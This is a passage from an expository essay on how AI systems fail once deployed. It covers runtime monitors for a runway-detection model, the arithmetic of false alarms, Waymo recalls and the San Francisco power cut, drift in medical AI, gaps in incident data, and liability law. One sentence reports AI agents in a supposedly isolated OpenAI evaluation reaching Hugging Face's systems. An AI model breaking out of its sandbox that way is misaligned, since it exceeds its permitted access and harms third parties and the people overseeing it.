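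### Three ways to monitor a component

A runtime monitor on each agent's inputs would probably have missed the change from one agent to nine, because every agent received an ordinary programming task. Monitors are better at detecting changes that appear in a sensor reading, an image or the model's internal calculations. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for each of these three kinds of change on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

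The conditions monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with stated limits. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees. The input monitor measured four properties of each image, including its brightness and amount of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with those of the training images. The model monitor checked values computed just before the model's final output and rejected detections for which these fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections during training.

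The test used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. By a strict standard for locating the runway, the model was wrong on 20.2 percent of them. These percentages follow from the published results:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 23 percent | 20 percent | 22 percent |
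| Input | 20 percent | 19 percent | 21 percent |
| Model | 20 percent | 8 percent | 38 percent |
| All three | 48 percent | 39 percent | 24 percent |

The three monitors together caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41 percent of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41 percent of the errors. The error rate was about 18 percent among the images they accepted, compared with about 20 percent among all images. The model monitor was clearly better than chance, while the other two were barely better.

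This comparison slightly understates the conditions monitor's performance. The monitor is meant to keep the aircraft within the stated limits, so it should reject an image outside them even if the model finds the runway. Dario and colleagues also deliberately used a simple input monitor. They still conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

The order changed when blur, fog, noise or extra brightness was added to the images. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82 percent of images. The input monitor rejected every image, while the model monitor caught only 6 percent of the errors because noise disturbs the internal numbers it relies on. But with moderate frosted-glass blur, the model was wrong on 39 percent of images, and the two monitors together caught only 29 percent of those errors. The conditions monitor could not detect any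 of these problems, because a blurred lens does not change the aircraft's position.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better monitor would mostly raise false alarms if the component rarely left its design envelope. Let q be the share of images from outside the envelope, d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f the share of ordinary images that it wrongly rejects. The share of alarms that are real is

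q · d / (q · d + (1 − q) · f)

Suppose 1 image in 10,000 comes from outside the conditions the component was built for, and the monitor correctly rejects 99 percent of these and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the rest. Among a million images, 100 come from outside those conditions, and the monitor rejects 99 of them. It also rejects 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary images. Only 99 of the 10,098 rejections, or about 1 in 100, are correct.

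Better detection cannot solve this, since the monitor already catches nearly everything. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. The problem also gets worse as the component improves. If the runway model were wrong on 1 image in 1,000 and the three monitors kept their rates, the model would be wrong on only about 1 in 800 rejected images.

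How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If a car slows down slightly for a few seconds, a hundred false alarms for every real one may be acceptable. If it stops in its lane each time, it may block a fire engine. If the alarm goes to a person, that person may soon learn to ignore it, and the monitor then becomes another control that is documented but has no effect in practice.

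Counting alarms over time can be more informative than reacting to each one. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, an operator should expect about 10 alarms in 1,000 ordinary images. If a new type of street light raises the rate to 5 percent, there will be about 50. No single alarm would show that conditions had changed, but 50 is far too many to be chance if the alarms are independent. Consecutive video images are not independent, so a real system would need counts from many separate trips. Such counts could reveal a gradual change if somebody records and reviews them.

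### Conditions that nobody represented

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a learned system may be unable to detect that it has left the conditions it was built for, because it cannot check for a safety-relevant feature it never learned to represent. For example, if few people in the training images wear yellow, the system may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It may also treat yellow tape around an accident as harmless plastic rather than a warning to keep out. The system could be confident in both mistakes.

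They add that there may be very many such hazards, each very rare. If there were 10,000 different hazards and a car met each one once in 10 million kilometres, it would meet a hazard every 1,000 kilometres on average. A test programme of one million kilometres would find only about 950 of them. Even if the developer fixed all of those 950, cars would still meet a hazard about every 1,100 kilometres.

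One response is to measure important conditions directly instead of relying on the model to detect them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They start from possible accidents, work back to conditions that could cause them, and give each condition a measurable scale, such as metres of visibility in fog. The car then uses these measurements to estimate how reliable its obstacle detector is. They also use an algorithm to refine the limits from simulated drives, and some of the results are odd. In the same light, fog and sun, one rule excludes speeds above 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. An engineer would have to resolve this before relying on the limits. The method also covers only conditions on the designers'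 list, so they would have to think of a condition such as yellow tape in advance.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, propose testing an out-of-distribution detector against the operational design domain. Everything the detector accepts as familiar should lie inside that domain. To look for exceptions, a manufacturer could first sell the system as driver assistance, with a human driving in varied conditions, and record what the cars encounter. The detector has made a mistake if it accepts a recorded scene from outside the domain. They acknowledge that some limits of the domain don't suit such a detector. If the domain is the city of Munich, a street image will rarely show whether the car is in Munich or another German city, but satellite navigation easily can.

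This reply is stronger than it may first appear, because a fleet covers much more ground than a test programme. In the invented example, 10,000 cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a year would meet each hazard about ten times a year and miss almost none. But reviewers may not recognise a hazard in the recordings. If the car classifies the tape as litter and drives through it without damage, nothing flags that moment for review. Koopman and Widen's argument therefore still applies to conditions that the system does not flag and reviewers have not thought to look for. Fleet data also describes past road conditions, which may have changed since.

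### The testers choose the shift

A component's overall error rate in use depends on its error rate in each condition and on how often each condition occurs. Experiments measure only the error rates, and only for the conditions the testers chose. A tumour detector's overall accuracy would be about 92 percent if 5 percent of its work came from hospitals like the fourth one in the test, and about 82 percent if half did.

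Testers also have reasons to choose conditions that cause trouble. Koh and colleagues left out real shifts that caused no large drop in performance, including changes of location in object recognition for driving and changes of year in product reviews. Their ten tests therefore show that shifts can seriously reduce performance, but not how often this happens. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise chose programming tasks on which earlier work had already found that teams were less safe.

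The list of tested conditions is never complete, which can make a component look safer than it is. Dario and colleagues tried five kinds of damage to images, at three strengths each, but did not test an insect on the lens or snow over half the runway markings. Earthquake engineers also choose which earthquake recordings to use in their tests, but they have long records of how often the ground shakes and how hard. Most AI components have no comparable records until they are in use, and those records may include conditions for which nobody has measured an error rate.

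## What happens to AI systems in service

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless taxi operated by Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

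The car had detected the hazard but failed to respond properly. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in a recall filing (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) that on higher-speed roads its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. The filing gives no cause. One plausible explanation is that the software wrongly weighed the danger of the flooded lane against the danger of stopping in fast traffic.

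Waymo restricted its cars the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. One event in one city was enough to show this because the whole fleet used the same software. Bridge owners can't generalise in this way, so after the I-35W collapse engineers had to check the gusset plates of other bridges one at a time.

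The interim remedy changed where and when the cars may drive, through weather-related controls and map changes. On 11 May, NHTSA wrote in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the final remedy was still under development, and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

The restriction is much like a weight limit posted on a weak bridge. The weakness remains, but the owner keeps the system away from the conditions that would expose it. Waymo owns every car, so it could apply the restriction to the whole fleet within a day. A bridge owner may take up to 30 days to put up a sign, and truck drivers can ignore it.

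A driver can compare a truck's weight with a weight limit, but Waymo has to predict where water will collect. A car that met a flash flood outside the predicted area would respond as poorly as before. If the controls keep cars away from 95 percent of floods, the risk falls to a twentieth of its original level. If the company later expands until its cars would meet four times as many floods without the controls, the risk rises to a fifth of the original level, even though the controls work as well as before.

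### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, which exposed its cars to construction zones at freeway speeds. The company has since restricted freeway driving three times because of these zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events of April and May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the later events, based on new recall documents.

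| Dates in 2026 | Events | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software and began to resume on 25 June |
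| 1 October to 9 November | 11 closed-lane incidents | Removed freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo's June update was supposed to help its driverless cars recognise construction zones, give them more weight against other freeway hazards, and slow down in uncertain situations. But on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the ban took effect on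 11 November. It remains in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

Of the 13 events in April and May, 12 happened on just two days, as one would expect when copies of the same software encounter the same cones. The 13 events may reflect only a few confusing road layouts, so they contain less information than 13 independent failures would.

For the same reason, a quiet period after a software update is weak evidence that the update worked. Suppose a layout that confuses the cars turns up about once every two months. Even if an update did nothing, the chance of three months without an incident would be 22 percent. A restriction on use is easier to verify, since a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane.

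Two other recalls concern cars that stopped and then set off too early. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because they could start moving again while a school bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, it filed another recall because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. A test that checked only whether the car stopped would have missed both problems. Waymo had fixed the software before it filed either recall.

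### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

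Delays can grow suddenly once requests exceed capacity, a cliff edge like those in nuclear plants. Suppose 20 people answer requests from cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long, but at 50 the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line faces a delay of more than seven minutes.

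Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now refining them "to match our current scale". The procedure relied on the assumption that staff could keep up with simultaneous requests. That assumption eroded as the fleet grew, because more vehicles send more requests at once. The Next Web reports that Waymo's fleet passed 2,000 vehicles by September 2025 and had nearly doubled by the flood recall the following spring.

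Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the backlog but also removes some of the human checks added for safety. More staff would have kept those checks but cost more.

Stopping under uncertainty is usually safe for one car but much less safe when many cars do it at once, because they can block ambulances and fire engines. Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the argument about unrepresented hazards in the previous section, told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning. A different fault had a similar effect in Wuhan in April 2026, leaving more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stuck in traffic, according to The Next Web. A safety assessment that considers one car at a time would miss this kind of failure.

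### Crash rates per mile

These failures are exceptions in a very good overall record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles, counting every crash regardless of fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
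| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, adjusted for the districts where Waymo drives most. For injuries, Waymo also adds an allowance for crashes not reported to the police. Its published percentages imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but outside evidence is consistent with them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4 percent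 higher in Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes alone statistically. A fleet needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below one per 100 million miles.

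The crash rates are also a poor measure of the failures described above. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeways where the cars entered closed lanes. Those incidents would not have counted on surface streets either, because they caused no collisions. A car that blocks a junction during a power cut also goes uncounted unless it is involved in a collision.

A hazard can cause injuries and still be too rare to notice in the overall crash rate. Suppose cars meet some rare condition once in 10 million miles, and one encounter in ten causes an injury crash. Over 271 million miles, that would add up to about 3 crashes. Waymo's record contains about 180 injury crashes, and chance alone could easily move that total by 13 in either direction. If the company expanded into places where the condition is ten times as common, the same mileage would produce about 27 such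 crashes. Those would be worth preventing, but they would still be few compared with the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it has avoided.

Although the cars' good average is a strong reason to keep them on the road, it gives little reason to assume that they can handle a condition they have rarely encountered.

### Medical AI after deployment

A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the medical records company Epic, performed worse at the University of Michigan than Epic had reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays there. The model gave a higher score to a stay with sepsis than to one without 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and the 76 to 83 percent Epic had reported.

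At the alert threshold studied, Epic's sepsis model raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. The study covered a single health system and an early version of the model, which Epic has since revised. It still shows that a developer's figures may not carry over to a new hospital, even before conditions there change.

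Wong and colleagues found that the number of daily sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals rose by 43 percent in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since the remaining patients were probably sicker. But nurses and doctors had to respond to them while they were dealing with the pandemic, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. Its staff could see the shift because the number of alerts jumped, but it would have been harder to notice if the model had begun to miss more patients.

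*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for shifts in patient data and applies it to the records of about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor compares new data with older data, so it can detect a shift before doctors know how each patient fared. It found shifts related to patients' demographics, hospital type, route of admission and laboratory tests. Not every shift is harmful, so a hospital still has to check whether the AI model's predictions have become worse.

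A drop in an AI system's performance can be difficult to detect in service. Suppose software reads 10,000 scans a year at one hospital, 100 of which show a disease, and its detection rate drops from 90 to 80 percent. It now misses 20 cases a year instead of 10. Each missed case looks like an ordinary error, and the hospital can count them only if it follows up patients whose scans the software marked as normal.

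The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has started to ask manufacturers how they will do this. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends a plan for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale. The plan should cover possible causes of a decline, such as a different patient population or changes in the data the device receives, and explain how the manufacturer will correct problems and inform users. In September 2025, the FDA also asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of such devices in practice and detect drift, which suggests that no method was settled yet.

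Problems can also appear early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 FDA-authorised devices. About 43 percent of them came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest inadequate testing before sale more than gradual drift, though a new device can also meet unfamiliar conditions on its first day in a hospital.

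### Watching the assumptions

In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, Nancy Leveson (2015), a safety engineer at MIT, proposes a way for companies to learn that an assumption has become false before it causes an accident. Engineers write down the assumptions on which a system's safety depends, and for each one they choose a sign that would show it weakening. She calls these signs assumption-based leading indicators.

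Leveson also distinguishes several ways to deal with an assumption. Shaping actions help keep it true. For example, Waymo's weather controls support the assumption that its cars won't meet deep water. Hedging actions prepare for the assumption's failure, for example by making the car stop at the water's edge. Signposts are events that should trigger a new assessment, such as expansion into a city with frequent flash floods. Leveson thinks engineers should not drop an assumption from the list just because they consider its failure unlikely, since such estimates are often poor.

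UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, connects this kind of monitoring to the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is no longer supported and somebody has to correct the system or the argument. General performance figures, such as a taxi company's average passenger waiting time, can be useful without supporting any claim about safety.

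Standing water makes a good example, with invented numbers. Suppose a safety case claims that cars will drive into impassable water on fast roads at most once in 100 million miles. The claim rests on two assumptions:

- The weather controls keep encounters with such water down to one in 10 million miles.
- The car stops or turns around in at least nine encounters out of ten.

If the fleet drives 3 million miles a week, it covers 39 million miles in 13 weeks. At the assumed rate, the expected number of encounters in that time is about 3.9, and the expected number of cars driving into the water is 0.39. The company could raise an alarm whenever a car drives into the water, or after eight encounters, whether or not any car drove in.

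| Alarm rule over 13 weeks | Chance of an alarm if the assumptions hold | Chance of an alarm if encounters triple |
|---|---|---|
| At least one car drives into the water | 32 percent | 69 percent |
| At least eight encounters | 5 percent | 90 percent |

Counting encounters is a much better way to detect a failure of the weather controls than counting the accidents they can lead to, because encounters are ten times as common. It can't show whether the car's response has become worse, so the company also needs to track the share of encounters in which the car slowed but didn't stop. In San Antonio, a single case was enough to show that the response was wrong, and Waymo was right not to wait for a statistical threshold.

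The calculation treats encounters as independent, but one storm could easily cause eight in an hour. The company should count separate storms or flooded sites as well as cars. It also has to find flooding the cars did not detect, since a car that classifies a flooded road as merely wet records no encounter. It could compare its cars' routes with rain gauge readings, road closures and passenger reports. Being able to make this comparison later is an advantage over a runtime monitor, which has to decide immediately with the information in the car.

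The same approach would have suited the power cut. The company assumed that staff could answer requests faster than they arrived, and it could have tracked the number of requests in each week's busiest minute as a share of what staff could handle. But this measure would have shown plenty of spare capacity on ordinary days, so the company would also have needed to simulate a city-wide outage each time the fleet grew.

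### What field data miss

A count of incidents involving driverless vehicles is hard to interpret without knowing how far they drove. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while mileage rose about 3.3 times. The total number of incidents therefore nearly doubled even as driving became safer per mile.

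The mileage for 2025 is an estimate based on Waymo's published milestones and its share of all driverless miles. That share was 49 percent by one measure and 68 percent by another, and the estimate uses the average. If the mileage up to 2024 stays the same, the 2025 rate would be about 4.3 with the 49 percent share and about 7.4 with the 68 percent share. The rate fell in either case, but by an uncertain amount.

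*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) has a more serious mismatch, because it divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone. The resulting rate is 1.67 incidents per million miles, and its apparent downward trend could be due to chance. Rates from different databases also can't be compared directly, because each database defines an incident differently.

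Companies also record driverless operation differently in federal crash reports. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of 2,450 crashes involving automated driving, Jang (2026) found that Waymo enters "none" for driver type, while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" for 2021 to 2024 therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity, because a company may tow a slightly damaged car that can't resume driving itself.

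About half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty, which lowers the number of people who can be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in crash severity between automated and human driving. This estimate does not apply to the difference in crash rates. Waymo points out that its airbag figures, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the car, show a similar reduction.

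The companies write the crash descriptions themselves and often leave out relevant facts. In at least 237 of 512 cases where a company named a police agency elsewhere in the form, its description didn't mention the police. At least 20 of 112 descriptions of crashes with a deployed airbag didn't mention the airbag. These omissions may be innocent, since the form already has fields for the information, but anyone who studies only the descriptions will miss it.

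The federal reports cover crashes, so they leave out most near misses. A car that drives through a construction zone without touching anything may leave no public record unless a worker complains, a passer-by films it or the company files a recall. After the power cut, a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, argued that Waymo should disclose much more about incidents. This would help researchers, but a company that reports every near miss may look less safe than a competitor that reports none.

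In medicine, the FDA's database of adverse events has similar gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. More than 98 percent of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. The other 800 or so devices probably didn't work almost perfectly. The database relies on someone recognising that a device malfunctioned or contributed to harm, and a doctor who misses a tumour that the software also missed may never learn of either mistake. The reports also don't show how many patients each device examined.

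Uses outside the conditions a system was designed for are the hardest events to count. A hospital may run software on scans from a new machine that the software's manufacturer never tested, without anyone considering this an incident. Isolation can fail in a similar way. In July 2026, AI agents in a supposedly isolated OpenAI evaluation reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That case became public because Hugging Face was affected, but if a breach of an assumed condition harms nobody, the only record may be in logs that no one has a reason to read.

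## Who is responsible when an assumption stops being true

When an escort starts letting cars onto the bridge beside an overweight truck, at least three parties could have noticed. The engineer assumed an empty lane, the escort had the job of keeping it empty, and the haulage company earned money from the heavier load. Each of them suggests a different principle:

- The party that relied on the condition must watch it.
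- The party that controls the condition must watch it.
- The party that gained from the smaller margin must watch it.

The main reason to put the duty on the party that relied on the condition is that this party is likely to know what depends on it. An engineer who used a load factor of 1.10 instead of 1.40 because a lane was assumed to be empty may be the only person who knows how much depends on that assumption. But the engineer has usually left the project by the time a truck enters the lane.

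The party that controls a condition can see a lapse first and can often correct it the same day. However, it may not know that anyone relies on that condition. A road authority that lets lane markings fade may never have heard that a carmaker depends on them, and it would be odd to hold the authority responsible for every assumption that strangers make about its roads.

The argument for holding responsible whoever gains from a smaller safety margin rests partly on fairness and partly on incentives. A company that keeps the savings while others bear the risk will tend to choose a margin that is too small. But the party that gains may be unable to observe whether the assumption still holds, so gain is a better basis for deciding who should pay than for deciding who should monitor the assumption.

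### New scanners at a hospital

Suppose the scan-reading software in the previous section looks for tumours, and its maker trained it on scans from one brand of scanner. Its detection rate fell from 90 to 80 percent, or ten more missed tumours a year, when the hospital bought scanners of another brand. Nobody told the maker about the purchase. Page 40 of the manual lists the scanner types the maker tested.

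The maker relied on the scanner type when it advertised the 90 percent, but it cannot see which scanners the hospital buys. The doctors also relied on the scanner type, without knowing they did.

The hospital controls the scanners, but that doesn't settle who in the hospital should have acted. The purchasing department compared prices and image quality and had no reason to open the manual of a different product. The radiologist who read page 40 of that manual three years ago may have left the hospital.

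The maker saved perhaps €300,000 by not collecting scans from other brands, and probably passed some of that on to the hospital as a lower price. Nobody can say how much, so the principle of gain doesn't identify one responsible party here.

Scan files normally record the make and model of the scanner, so the software could compare them with the list on page 40 and show a warning on the first morning. This would cost the maker very little. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For the scanner brand, that is the maker, even though the hospital controls which scanner it uses.

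The hospital and the maker share responsibility for changes that leave no trace in the file. If the hospital starts a screening programme and sends healthier patients with smaller tumours, only its own staff know. The hospital should tell the maker, and the maker should work out whether the change matters. But the maker must first tell the hospital which changes to report, and staff could easily miss a line on page 40.

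### Many hands

Dividing a duty in this way creates a risk that nobody will carry it out. Suppose the purchasing department, the radiologists, the IT staff and the maker each have a 30 percent chance of asking whether the new scanners suit the software. If they act independently, the chance that nobody asks is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. With a single named person who asks 90 percent of the time, it would be 10 percent. The real figure for the four is probably higher than 24 percent, because people ask less often when they think someone else has asked, as the AI agents in teams did.

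When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He argued that each official should answer for their own contribution, including what they failed to do, and rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) thought that learning machines create a deeper problem, which he named the responsibility gap. He argued, roughly, that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough to predict it and can control it. Neither the makers nor the operators of a machine that learns from experience can do this. He concluded that nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible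 for some of the harm they do.

The scanner case shows a weakness in this argument. The maker could not have predicted which tumours the software would miss, but it could easily have predicted that a new brand of scanner would cause more misses. Someone who could foresee the kind of failure and chose to sell or use the system anyway is responsible. Similarly, the law in many places makes a dog's owner pay for a bite even if the owner couldn't predict when it would happen. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues more generally that our ways of holding people to account are flexible enough to cope.

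Payment doesn't close every responsibility gap, though. John Danaher (2016) pointed out that people also want to blame someone for a serious harm, and when a robot causes it, there may be no appropriate person to blame. Matthias's argument is also stronger for hazards that nobody could have listed in advance, such as the yellow tape that a driverless car mistakes for litter.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described nearly the opposite danger, in which people blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. At the hospital, the radiologist who confirmed the software's clean result would be an obvious candidate for that blame.

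A critic could object that the phrase excuses operators too easily, because they sometimes deserve the blame. A fair test is whether the operator had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. The radiologist had the time and authority but could not have known that the software had become worse.

### Designers, owners and inspectors

The law on structures has had longer to divide these duties. A designer must take reasonable care in the design but usually has no duty to check the structure after the owner takes it over. The owner must maintain and inspect it, and an outside inspector must do what the contract covers. This leaves a gap when an assumption was sound at first, the structure is in good repair, and only the surroundings have changed, as the ships passing the Key Bridge did.

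A designer's liability for mistakes also ends after some years. The usual time limit for a lawsuit often starts when someone suffers harm or discovers it. A statute of repose starts at a fixed event, such as the completion of a bridge, so it can run out before the bridge hurts anyone. ConstructionRisk's *Statute of repose bars indemnification claim against engineer that designed bridge* (2011) quotes the Minnesota courts' rationale that after a certain point "a potential defendant should be immune from liability for past conduct".

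One argument for limiting how long a designer can be held liable is that evidence is lost over time. James Duffy O'Connor, a lawyer who represented the successor to the I-35W bridge's designer, describes a drawing that no one can authenticate and no one alive can remember. Some old letters suggested that the state had insisted on the type of steel. Another argument is that a designer has no say in what an owner adds to a bridge decades later. But an undersized plate stays undersized, and a limit that suits a leaking roof may be far too short for a bridge that the public will use for 75 years.

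### The I-35W litigation

Sverdrup & Parcel signed the design contract for the bridge in 1962 and certified the plans in 1965, and the builders had largely finished by 1967. The firm became part of Jacobs Engineering in a 1999 merger. The Minnesota Supreme Court, ruling on the state's claim against Jacobs in *In re* (2011), applied a 15-year repose period and concluded that claims over the design had expired in 1982, 25 years before the collapse.

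Victims sued two firms that had worked on the bridge more recently: URS, which the state had hired in 2003 to inspect it and determine what maintenance it needed, and PCI, which was resurfacing the road in 2007. Both firms then tried to pass the cost on to Jacobs. A 2008 state law set up a compensation scheme, under which the state paid 179 claimants about $37 million, an average of roughly $207,000. The same law let the state recover this money from any third party to the extent that it had contributed to the disaster, "notwithstanding" any other law.

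The court held that this one word revived the state's claim, even though the repose period had run out decades earlier. It rejected Jacobs's argument that the expiry had given it a constitutionally protected right that the legislature could not later take away. But the state's separate claim under the 1962 contract remained barred because no law had clearly revived it. Faegre Drinker's *Court Dismisses Engineer's Claims Against 35W Bridge Designer* reports that, in an earlier appeal, URS could not recover from Jacobs either.

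Associated Press' *Supreme Court won't block suit in I-35W bridge collapse* (2012) reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear Jacobs's appeal. MPR News' *Court rulings on I-35W bridge rattle builders* (2012) reports that the outcome alarmed builders because a legislature could now reopen a liability that a firm and its insurers had long considered closed.

URS, the firm that inspected the bridge, settled with victims for about $52 million in 2010. Jacobs, the successor of the firm that made the mistake, settled with the state for about $9 million in 2012. URS paid nearly six times as much as Jacobs, though neither settlement was a finding of fault.

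None of this money gave anyone a reason to recalculate the plates while the bridge was standing. The designer faced no claim from 1982 on, and the state's load ratings left out the plates. A longer period of liability might not have helped, because a firm that can still be sued has a strong reason to keep quiet about an old error it finds. Repose at least removes that reason. A better rule might protect a designer who reports an old error and punish one who hides it.

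### A duty to keep the information current

England has gone further for tall residential buildings. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022, five years after a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. For occupied residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, the Act creates the role of accountable person, usually the owner or the body responsible for repairs.

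The accountable person must assess the risks of structural failure and the spread of fire. They must reassess them at regular intervals and whenever they have reason to suspect that the last assessment is no longer valid. They must also keep the building's safety information, which officials call the golden thread, up to date and hand it to whoever takes over the role.

The regular intervals matter most when an assumption erodes slowly, because gradual change may never give anyone a specific reason for suspicion. The role also passes from owner to owner, so the duty continues when a firm merges or an engineer retires. If a similar duty had covered bridges and ship collisions, someone in Maryland would have had to check the size of the ships.

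The Act does not cover bridges, and it can exclude a six-storey block made of large concrete panels. An accountable person cannot easily recheck a 1960s assumption that nobody wrote down. Like Minnesota's legislature, Parliament revived old claims. For homes completed before 28 June 2022, it extended the time limit for certain claims about defective work from 6 years to 30.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a legal counterpart to the design envelope. *Article 3*, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines a system's "intended purpose" to include its conditions of use. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, states those conditions in its manual, sales material and technical documents, so page 40 has legal weight. The provider also has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and it can easily foresee that hospitals will replace their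 scanners.

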